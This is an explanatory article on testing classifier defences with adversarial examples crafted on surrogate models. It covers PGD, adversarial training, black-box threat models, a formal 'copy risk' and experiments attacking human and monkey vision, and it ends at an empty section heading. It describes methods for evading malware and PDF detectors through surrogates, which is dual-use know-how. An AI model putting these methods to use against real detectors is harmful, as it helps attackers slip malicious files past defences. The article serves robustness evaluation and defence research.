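# Testing defences with adversarial examples made on the attacker's best copy of the model

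## What does it mean to attack a model through a copy of it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as labelling a photograph as a cat or a truck, or a file as malicious or harmless. Most classifiers today learn to do this from labelled examples, and they tend to be vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes to an input, which can make them give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

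An attacker who can't read the classifier to compute the change directly can find or build a similar model, compute the change there, and send the altered input to the real one. This works often enough that secrecy alone is a poor defence. When someone tests a defence this way, the result depends heavily on how good a copy they let the attacker have. The strictest test allows the best copy that anyone could make.

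The *target* is the defended model that the attacker wants to fool. A *copy* is any model that the attacker can read and uses in place of the target. It is also called a surrogate, substitute or proxy model. In a *direct attack*, the attacker makes the adversarial example on the target itself, with full knowledge of it. In a *copy attack*, the attacker makes the example on a copy, and the attack succeeds only if the example also fools the target, which is called *transfer*.

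### Losses, gradients and budgets

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers $x$, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. It puts them through many layers of arithmetic, governed by its parameters $\theta$ (the weights), and produces a probability for each class. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong that output is when the true label is $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. This loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

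Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss. The developer computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and uses it to change the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and computes $\nabla_x L$ instead, which lists how fast the loss changes with each number in the input. They then change the input in the direction that raises the loss.

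A linear classifier shows why tiny changes are enough. Its score is $g(x) = \langle w, x \rangle + b$, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its gradient is the weight vector $w$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If the weights average 0.01 in size, an attacker who moves every number by 0.03, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by about 0.9. Each change is small, but the effects of all 3,072 add up. Neural networks aren't linear, but near a given image they are often close enough to linear for the same method to work.

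Attacking a model is trivial without a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the common definition, in which $x'$ is an adversarial example for a natural input $x$ if the model misclassifies $x'$ and $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For images, the distance is usually the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A typical budget is 8/255, or 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale that computers use to store brightness.

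The budget assumes that changes this small never alter what the image really shows, which is false for large budgets. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats imperfectly, but defend the budgets because they are well defined. They also think a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

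### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard method for finding adversarial examples within a budget. (The attacker actually climbs the loss. The name comes from descending on its negative.) Each round applies the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which under the $\ell_\infty$ norm just means clipping. In order, the attacker does this:

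1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move each pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Clip any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the edge of the range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. A pixel whose original value is 100 may therefore range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and its slope is positive, it goes to 107. If the slope is still positive, it would then go to 109, which step 4 cuts to 108. By then all the other pixels have moved too, so the slope may have changed sign, in which case the pixel goes back to 106. Using only the sign of the slope makes sense because every pixel has its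 own limit and the attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel less than the limit allows.

An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full allowed size $\epsilon$, to $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$. It takes little compute, but it uses the slope at the starting point for the whole step.

PGD could get stuck on a poor local peak of the loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

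### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The best-established defence puts the attack inside the training loop. In adversarial training the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images against the network in its current state, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. Formally, this looks for parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

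in which the inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. The strength of the attack used in training matters a great deal, as the results of Mądry and colleagues for one network architecture on CIFAR-10 show:

| Training images | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
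| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images looks almost invulnerable when tested only with FGSM, but it classifies no images correctly under PGD. Training had fitted it to the narrow set of alterations that FGSM produces.

Testers measure a model under attack by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after the attack. This figure is meaningful only with a stated attack and budget. Ideally, the attack would make the worst permitted change to each input, but Carlini and colleagues note that computing this exactly is usually intractable, so testers run the strongest attacks they have. The figure they publish is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack may lower it. Many papers now use AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes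 as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

The perturbation budget matters just as much. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), PGD-trained networks of the same architecture have a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

Nearly a decade of work has raised these numbers without closing the gap. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 and finds robust accuracies of 27–64%, compared with 82–94% on unaltered images. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests a different set of models, drawn from the public leaderboard RobustBench, the strongest of which has a robust accuracy of 70.69%.

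### The attack in three steps

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can compute $\nabla_x L$ for the target, which takes its weights. A copy attack gets around this.

The attacker first obtains a copy whose parameters $\hat\theta$ they can read. They then run PGD or a similar method with $\hat\theta$ in place of $\theta$, which gives an altered input $x'$ with a high loss on the copy. Finally, they submit $x'$ to the target. In the pure form of the attack, they do this without having tested $x'$ on the target first, and they can't correct it afterwards. According to *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 published attacks, success depends on how similar the two models are, particularly in their boundaries between classes, and on how well the attack finds alterations that aren't specific to the copy.

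The idea comes from both deep learning and security research. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that an alteration computed on one network could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. This was surprising because it might have seemed likely that such fragile errors were accidents of a particular training run. Security researchers had already published work on attacks against deployed classifiers. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Biggio and Roli, traces that work back well before the deep-learning results, including a dedicated workshop as early as 2007.

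An early and very clear copy attack comes from that second tradition. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared at a conference in 2013, attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Adding keywords is easy, but removing them tends to break the file, so the attacker could only add them, up to a set number. An attacker with perfect knowledge of a linear classifier could almost always evade it by adding 5 to 10 keywords.

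The paper also tested a limited-knowledge attacker, who knew which features the detector used and what type of classifier it was, but not its parameters or training data. This attacker collected 100 files, a fifth of the size of the original training set, labelled them with the detector's outputs, trained a copy on them and attacked the copy. The files crafted against the copy evaded the real detector only slightly less often than those crafted with perfect knowledge. These were small models on about a hundred features, and a modern image network is much harder to copy from 100 examples.

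### The copies an attacker may hold

The closest possible copy is the model itself. If the developer has published the weights, or someone has leaked them, the attacker can run the target on their own machine, and attacking the copy is the same as attacking the target directly.

Sometimes the attacker has the exact model and still can't run PGD on it. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero and the attacker has no gradient to follow. For the gradient calculation only, the attacker can use a copy of the model that differs in one part: it replaces the rounding with a smooth function that does roughly the same thing, such as leaving the pixel unchanged.

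An attacker who knows the architecture, the training data and the training method but lacks the weights can train a copy of the model. The copy starts from different random values and ends with different weights. Mądry and colleagues measured how much weaker an attack becomes when it is computed on such a copy. Their CIFAR-10 target had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Seven steps of PGD on the target's exact weights cut accuracy to 50.0%, and the same attack computed on a retrained copy cut it to 64.2%.

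They also tried a copy with the same architecture, trained on ordinary images without the defence. The target kept 86.0% accuracy, so this copy was close to useless for the attack.

If the recipe is secret too, the attacker may still be able to send inputs to the target and train a model on its answers, as Biggio and colleagues did. In their case the relabelling hardly mattered, because the target's answers nearly always matched the true labels. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a version in which the attacker knew only that the target was a deep network, but could see its outputs for inputs of their choosing. Building such copies is a research field called model extraction.

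Finally, the attacker can download a public model for the same task. This requires no training and no contact with the target, and it probably gives the worst copy. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, similarly ranks transfer as easiest between networks of the same architecture trained on different data, harder between architectures, and hardest between tasks.

That ranking leaves out how the copy was trained, which can matter more than its architecture. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used four small networks as copies and eight larger ones as targets, on ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.09% accuracy on average when the copies had ordinary training, but 13.16% when the copies were adversarially trained too. So a public model with a similar defence may serve an attacker better than an undefended model with the right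 architecture, although the two papers used different data and budgets, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### White, grey and black boxes

Most papers reduce all this to two or three labels. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. A black-box attacker can't see the model's internals. Grey-box is a loose term for anything in between. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising the PDF study, applies it to the limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the features and the type of classifier. Mądry and colleagues count an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data as black-box.

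Suya and colleagues show that the term "black-box" covers many different kinds of attack. They sort attacks by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, what the target returns (only the predicted label, scores for the top few classes, or scores for all of them), how far the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data, and whether there are enough data to train a useful model. They also note separately whether the attacker has a ready-made public model. The main categories make 24 combinations, and half of these had no published attack. One of the combinations without an attack is the case Suya and colleagues consider most relevant in practice, in which the attacker has plenty of data that only somewhat resemble the target's.

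Even this scheme doesn't separate copies that reproduce the target's defence from copies that don't, and the success of a copy attack depends on that distinction. Mądry and colleagues attacked their target through a retrained copy with the defence and through an undefended copy. Both attacks count as black-box and fall into the same one of the 24 combinations, because in both the attacker has the full training set and makes no queries. The target's accuracy was 64.2% against the retrained copy and 86.0% against the undefended one, and the defence accounted for the entire difference.

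## Why should a robust model withstand attacks made on its most accurate copy?

Someone has to decide whether the network that Mądry and colleagues defended is 86.0% robust, as the undefended copy suggests, or 64.2%, as the retrained copy does. The argument for the lower one, and for going lower still if anyone can build a better copy, has four premises:

1. The developer can't count on keeping the design of the defence secret.
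2. The attacker acts after the developer has fixed the defence, and can fit the attack to it.
3. Copies improve as attackers spend time and money on them, so robustness that rests on a poor copy expires.
4. If an alteration made on a copy fools the target, it was an adversarial example for the target all along. A defence that seemed to hold up under direct attack had only hidden it.

The conclusion is that a model counts as robust only if it withstands attacks made on the best copy that anyone could make. ("Best" means most useful to the attacker, which usually goes with being most accurate.)

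### Keeping the design secret

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning, and think it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker can't see inside the model. They allow a developer to keep small secrets if, like a good key, these are easy to replace and impossible to extract.

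This rule is a precaution, and they offer no data on how often the designs of defences leak. But the figures from Mądry and colleagues give an idea of how much a model's apparent accuracy can depend on secrecy. The attacker's undefended copy lacked only adversarial training, the best-known defence. About 22 points of the target's apparent accuracy depended on the attacker not guessing that the developer had used it.

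A developer who treats the weights as the key gets much weaker protection than a good cipher provides. Someone who knows the cipher but not the key can read practically nothing. An attacker who lacked only the model's weights, and used the retrained copy instead, did about three-fifths of the damage that the same attack did with the weights.

### Moving second and spending more

Researchers tuned existing attacks against earlier defences, so an off-the-shelf attack may do badly against a new defence even if that defence isn't robust. An attacker who has read about the defence can adapt the attack to it. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend as long as it takes. They see no justification for threat models in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and a co-author once used such a model to show that some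 defences failed even against an uninformed attacker, and they now discourage others from citing that work to justify using one.

The record of past defences supports their view. They report that most published defences were soon found to have been evaluated wrongly or incompletely. They also count only one paper that re-tests old defences for every ten that propose new ones, so many of the defences not yet broken have probably never been seriously attacked.

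The developer can also respond, for example by retraining the model every week so that attackers always hold an old copy. This would help against someone who is slowly reconstructing the exact weights, but it would do little against someone who has the training recipe. Last week's copy and this week's target would then be two models trained the same way, the situation that gave 64.2%. To gain more than that, the developer would have to keep inventing new defences.

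The premise that copies improve with effort is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify how quickly they improve or imply that a copy ever becomes perfect.

### Hidden and removed adversarial examples

Whether the target misclassifies an image doesn't depend on how anyone found the image. When the tester runs PGD directly on the defence that rounds every pixel, PGD has no gradient to follow, so it barely changes the image and the tester records a high robust accuracy. If the tester then runs PGD on a copy without the rounding, it may find an altered image that also fools the target. That image was within the budget during the direct attack too, but PGD couldn't find it without a gradient.

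Carlini and colleagues point out that gradient masking can defeat attacks that follow the model's gradients, even when it leaves the set of adversarial examples as large as before. Attacks made on a copy of the model are particularly good at getting around gradient masking because they never use the target's own gradients.

The fourth premise is the most certain because it is nearly true by definition. It still assumes that the budget is too small to change the true class, which is more plausible for 8 brightness levels than for the larger changes in some of the experiments on people described below.

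The argument is weakest in that it works in only one direction. If an alteration transfers, the target certainly has an adversarial example, but if nothing transfers, the target may have none or its weak spots may differ from the copy's. The direct attack by Mądry and colleagues cut accuracy about 14 points further than the same attack through the retrained copy. The copy attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least that share of the images, even though the copy differed from the target only in its weights. The premises show that withstanding attacks on the best copy is necessary for robustness, but not that it is sufficient.

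Carlini and colleagues recommend the copy attack as one check within a direct evaluation, which is good advice for anyone who has the weights. They say the tester should choose a substitute as similar to the target as possible and expect the copy attack to work less well than the direct attack. If the copy attack works better, something is wrong with the direct attack.

### What the test is for

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for testing robustness, and the argument comes out differently for each.

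One justification for a defence is security. Spammers want to get past spam filters, and advertisers past ad-blockers. All four premises apply here, but time and cost limit the conclusion. If the developer will replace a filter in six months, it only has to withstand copies that attackers could build in that time and would find worth the cost. Carlini and colleagues ask that a defence justified by security model a realistic adversary, and they doubt that many people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs. Whether it is generally more realistic to assume a weaker attacker is a separate dispute.

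Another reason is to measure worst-case reliability, even when no attacker is expected. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching this, whereas an attack searches for the failure deliberately. It doesn't matter here whether the design is secret or how hard the model is to copy, because glare and dirt on a lens can cause a failure without anyone knowing the weights. Only the claim about hidden adversarial examples still matters. The developer has the weights and should attack the model directly, using a copy to check that the gradients aren't misleading. Withstanding these attacks is strong evidence of reliability, but a failure is harder to interpret, since one that takes thousands of gradient calculations to find may almost never happen by chance.

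The last reason is to compare machines with people. Carlini and colleagues call the gap in adversarial robustness between them "astonishingly large", because small perturbations can reduce an image classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. But testers attack the classifier using its own gradients, while they can attack people only through copies. Until recently, those copies were networks not built to resemble human vision very closely, so some of the gap could come from the quality of the copy.

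### Attacking brains through copies

Biological vision is a natural test case for the argument because nobody can run PGD on a brain. It seems very robust, but nobody has ever had a good copy of it to attack.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to improve their copy of the human visual system. They combined ten image networks and computed alterations that fooled all ten at once. They gave each network a first layer that blurred the image increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does. To make the people more like the copy, they showed each of the 38 subjects an image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast noise patterns. This is thought to leave the brain little time for feedback from higher areas to lower ones. Subjects then pressed one of two buttons to choose between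 cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

The alteration could change brightness by up to 32 levels out of 255, enough for people to notice. Any noise this strong might make an image harder to recognise, so the experimenters also showed images with the same alteration added upside down. Flipping the alteration keeps its statistics but stops it lining up with the picture. In another condition, they took an image that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane in a cat-or-dog session, and altered it by up to 40 levels towards one of the two.

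The alterations had a modest effect. Subjects shown an image from neither class picked the attacker's chosen class more often than chance in all three groups. When the right answer was available, they made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the clean ones or those with the flipped alteration, though the difference from the flipped ones was only marginally significant for spiders and snakes. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the drop in accuracy at about 10%, while the attacks succeeded 57–89% of the time on two networks that hadn't been among the ten.

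People who could look for as long as they liked generally weren't fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Perhaps feedback in the brain makes people robust when they have time to use it. Or perhaps people remain highly vulnerable, but alterations computed on networks without feedback don't transfer to them. Their experiment can't distinguish between these, because attacks made on a copy without feedback would fail under either explanation.

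Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, went past the person's answer and attacked neurons. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of a macaque monkey, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. For each site $i$ they wanted the largest change in response that a small alteration $\delta$ could cause:

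$$s_i(x, \epsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} \left| r_i(x) - r_i(x + \delta) \right|$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the site's response to image $x$. They divided the average of this over many images by the normal spread of the site's responses, so that they could compare neurons with units in artificial networks. The budget here is an $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with each pixel value running from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white costs 1.73.

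They built the copy from an adversarially trained network with an added output for each site, and improved it in a daily loop:

1. Run PGD on the copy to find the alterations that should move each site most.
2. Show the monkey the original and altered images, and record the responses.
3. Retrain the copy on those responses.
4. Repeat the next day with new images.

These results show how quickly copies can improve. Between the second day and the sixth, the training data grew from 20,000 samples to 100,000, and the effect of the attack at a budget of 1 grew 2.7-fold. Stopping on the second day would have made the neurons seem far more robust than they are. At a budget of 1, people asked whether an image had changed were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

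On the final day, the neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained ones. The comparison favours the neurons, because Guo and colleagues attacked the artificial units directly and kept the best of 100 attempts, but could attack the neurons only through the copy. The figure for the neurons is therefore a lower bound on their sensitivity, which a better copy could raise.

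A later study, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), measured how inaccurate such copies still are. The researchers fitted a model to about ten IT sites at a time and used it to design subtle changes to images that would push the sites' joint activity in a chosen direction while disturbing it as little as possible in others. In four experiments on three monkeys, each targeting combinations of sites, the intended shift was typically 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended shift. The model mostly predicted correctly which directions would be easiest, but it overestimated the size of the effect.

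None of this shows that a monkey would misidentify anything, because later stages of the brain might correct errors in individual neurons, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment most directly relevant to the argument is therefore one that tested people's answers.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, varied only the copy used in the attack. They computed alterations on several networks with the same architecture, one trained ordinarily and the others trained adversarially at different strengths. The 119 online subjects saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and chose among nine kinds of animal. Alterations made on the ordinary network barely affected their answers, but with the same $\ell_2$ limit of 30, alterations made on an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of them. When the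 experimenters aimed for a particular wrong animal, subjects chose it about 60% of the time, against a chance rate of about 11%.

An experimenter who had only the ordinary network would have concluded that people were robust at this budget. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, which also counts against the idea that people are safe once they have time to look.

To make the comparison with machines fairer, Gaziv and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained network through a copy (a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start). Disrupting people to the same degree still took an alteration about twice as large, so people came out more robust than the network, though the copy matched the network more closely than it matched them.

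### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, think that people have no true adversarial examples. They want to use the same definition for people as for machines, under which an attacker can take any image, choose any wrong class and cause that misclassification with a tiny change. An ordinary network will label a photograph of bananas as a crocodile after a change of at most 1% of the brightness range per pixel. They conjecture that no such change would make a person see a crocodile.

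Wichmann and Geirhos consider the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues a reasonable study of small effects under extreme conditions, but they object when people cite it as proof of human adversarial examples. Its subjects were right only about 75% of the time to begin with, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The classes were easily confused pairs, and the images extended well into peripheral vision. Wichmann and Geirhos also doubt that such examples exist because people recognise objects mainly by shape, which a tiny alteration can't change much. They concede that the answer is strictly unknown, and say that fooling people in a forced choice between banana and crocodile, shown in central vision for at least 100–200 milliseconds and altered within the 1% budget, would prove them wrong.

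The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues meets most of these conditions, but not the budget. Their images contain 150,528 numbers. Changing every one of them by 1% gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 3.9, so their budget of 30 was nearly eight times as large. On the same scale, the human experiments look like this:

| Experiment | Copy | Viewing time | Budget ($\ell_2$) | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
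| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten networks with retinal blurring | 63–71 ms | About 49 | Accuracy about 10% lower |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Ordinary network | 200 ms | 30 | Very little |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Adversarially trained network | 200 ms | 30 | About 90% of answers changed |
| Test proposed by Wichmann and Geirhos | Any | At least 100–200 ms | 3.9 at most | None known |

With a budget of 30, the subjects also may not have made a mistake. Guo and colleagues, citing work by Tramèr and others, note that above a budget of about 20 an attacker can fool people without any model, by pasting in a small picture of the target object. Gaziv and colleagues found that blending in a real image of the target animal had no effect within their budget, but blending is a clumsier edit than pasting. (Lee and DiCarlo worked on both papers.) If nine people in ten no longer see a dog in an altered picture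 of a dog, it isn't clear that the picture still shows one. Elsayed and colleagues could rely on viewers with unlimited time to settle what an image showed, but that isn't possible when an attack works at any viewing time.

The conjecture has not been refuted so far. If it is right, something in the brain must correct large errors in IT responses, because Guo and colleagues needed a budget of only about 2.5 to 4 to make an IT site respond as strongly to its least preferred category as to its most preferred one.

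Current copies may also be too poor to find what the conjecture rules out. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, argue that alterations can transfer to people even when a network matches human vision only in part. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagree, and asked 60 people which of the two was right. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6–51.3% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another. The average had to be about 50%, since anyone who sided with one classifier sided against the other, so the informative result is that none of the four did noticeably better than the rest.

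Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The best available copies of human vision still classify images quite differently from people, so failing to find human adversarial examples at the 1% budget with one of them would be weak evidence that there are none.

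## How can the threat model be written down precisely?

Whether people seemed robust depended on the budget, the viewing time and the copy that each experimenter chose. The same is true of networks, so anyone who claims a network is robust has to state which attacks the claim covers. This statement, the threat model, usually sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute, whether the developer cares about security or only about reliability.

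### Worst-case risk

One common definition of robustness, which Carlini and colleagues give, is the expected worst-case loss at a given budget. If the loss simply counts errors (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), this becomes the worst-case risk of a target $f$:

$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\, D(x,x') \leq \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y]\right]$$

The maximum is 1 if the target mislabels any permitted version of the image. Suppose a target mislabels 130 of 1,000 test images without an attack, and another 410 have at least one adversarial example within the budget. Its worst-case risk is 54%, so its robust accuracy under a perfect attack is 46%.

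Nothing in this definition depends on what the attacker knows. An adversarial example counts even if nobody could ever find it.

### Copy risk

Copy risk brings the attacker in. Let $K$ be what they know at the start, and let $B$ be their resources, which include computing time, queries to the target and the number of altered images they may submit. Their strategy has two parts: a procedure $b$ that builds a copy $\hat f$, and an attack $a$ that uses the copy to alter each image within the budget. Copy risk is the error rate that the best affordable strategy causes on the target:

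$$C_\epsilon(K, B) = \sup_{(b,a)} \; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P_K}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(\hat f, x, y)) \neq y\big]\Big]$$

Here $P_K$ is the probability distribution over targets that fit the attacker's knowledge. If the attacker knows the whole training recipe but not the random starting values, $P_K$ covers all the networks that the recipe might produce.

Averaging over $P_K$ matters because, for any one fixed target, some strategy ignores $K$ and happens to write down the target's exact weights. An attacker wouldn't know to choose that strategy, so they must commit to a strategy before learning which target they face. Testers can break this rule by accident. If they make 20 copies and count an attack on an image as successful when any of the 20 alterations works, they have given the attacker 20 submissions per image, which should be included in $B$.

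This formula for copy risk combines separately published definitions and isn't itself standard. The budgeted worst case comes from Carlini and colleagues. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli define the best attack as the one that maximises an objective depending on the attacker's knowledge. Biggio and colleagues had already replaced the target with a copy. They looked for the altered file $x$, within a maximum distance of the original file, that gets the lowest maliciousness score $\hat g(x)$ from the copy. The limit on resources resembles the "budget" constraints, such as a maximum number of queries, in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018).

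### Copy risk can't exceed worst-case risk

The proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(\hat f, x, y)) \neq y\big] \;\leq\; \max_{x':\, D(x,x') \leq \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y] \quad \text{for every strategy, target and image}$$

$$C_\epsilon(K, B) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P_K}\big[R_\epsilon(f)\big]$$

The first line holds because the maximum is taken over all permitted images, including the one the attacker submits. The second line follows from averaging both sides of the first and then taking the best strategy.

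Copy risk is never below the target's ordinary error rate, because the attacker can always submit the image unaltered. Any higher error rate that testers measure is only a lower bound on copy risk, since a better attacker with the same knowledge might cause more errors.

This explains an apparent conflict in how researchers describe direct attacks. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, treats an attack with perfect knowledge as an upper bound on how far a system's performance can fall. This holds for the best possible direct attack but not for every run of PGD, since a copy attack can lower performance further than a poor run does.

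A low copy risk, however, doesn't guarantee a low worst-case risk. Imagine a target that labels every unaltered image correctly but can be fooled by exactly one allowed alteration of each. For a random half of the images, that alteration is brightening a certain pixel by the full budget, and for the other half, it is darkening that pixel by the same amount. The attacker knows all this except which images are in which half. Every image has an adversarial example, so the worst-case risk is 100%. But an attacker with no queries can only guess, so the copy risk is 50%. If the attacker may first test one altered version of each image, the copy risk rises to 100%, although the target hasn't changed.

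The two risks are equal when the attacker has the exact weights and unlimited computing time. If the attacker lacks either, a low copy risk is evidence only about that attacker.

### Two readings of "best copy"

The formula also settles an ambiguity. The best copy could mean the one with the highest fidelity, i.e. the one that most often gives the same output as the target:

$$\hat f_{\text{fidelity}} = \arg\max_{\hat f} \; \Pr_x\big[\hat f(x) = f(x)\big]$$

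Or it could mean the one whose attacks succeed most often:

$$\hat f_{\text{attack}} = \arg\max_{\hat f} \; \max_a \; \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(a(\hat f, x, y)) \neq y\big]$$

Biggio and colleagues say it "stands to reason" that an attacker who wants a copy to approximate the detector closely should train it on the detector's own answers. This is sensible, but how well a copy matches its target on ordinary images may be a poor guide to how well it matches on altered ones. An ordinary network of the type that Mądry and colleagues used gets 95.2% of test images right and their defended target gets 87.3% right, so the two must agree on at least 82.5% of them. Yet attacks made on an undefended copy had almost no effect on the target.

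A perfect copy can also be a bad one to attack. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), even an attacker who knows the trained classifier may do better to optimise the attack on a copy with a smoother objective function. *Wild Patterns* gives the example of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, so an attacker can run a gradient attack on a differentiable copy instead. PGD doesn't work on the tree itself, even though the tree has a fidelity of 100%.

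Copy risk uses the second reading, since it counts only errors on the target. It also requires choosing the copy and the attack together, because a mediocre copy may do well with an attack that allows for its faults. For example, Biggio and colleagues added a term to their method that steers the altered file towards regions with many known harmless files, where the copy's estimates are more reliable.

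### Knowledge as a set of oracles

So far $K$ is only a letter. The most detailed proposal for filling it in comes from Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*. They describe each thing that the attacker knows as an information extraction oracle, an imaginary machine that takes a query and returns information. One oracle returns the target's weights. Another returns the target's scores for an image the attacker sends, and keeps count of how many queries remain. They sort the oracles into four categories:

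- Model: the weights, the exact architecture, a list of possible architectures that includes the right one, the scores for queried images, or just the predicted labels.
- Data: the training data, other data from the same distribution, or data from elsewhere.
- Training: the exact training function, or some fact about it, such as which loss it uses.
- Defence: the defence with its exact parameters, the defence without them, or a list of possible defences.

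They then order the oracles within each category. One oracle dominates another if the attacker could work out the second one's answers from the first one's in a reasonable time (formally, in randomised polynomial time). An attacker can compute the scores for any image from the weights and read off the label from the scores, so weights dominate scores and scores dominate labels. Shorter lists of candidates dominate longer ones that include them, so a list of three architectures that contains the right one dominates a list of ten that contains those three.

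Some pairs of oracles can't be ordered, such as one that returns the target's architecture and one that returns its label for an image, because neither answer reveals the other. An attacker with both has a combined oracle that returns both answers.

If one oracle dominates another in this ordering, an attacker with the first can do anything an attacker with the second can, so copy risk can't be lower, as long as $B$ leaves enough computing time to work out the missing answers. That condition matters because the four categories don't include computing power. Fenaux and Kerschbaum mention it among the things an attacker may have, but their scheme doesn't record it, apart from the query count. An attacker with the training recipe and one graphics card would get the same classification as one with the recipe and a data centre.

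### The attacker-defender game

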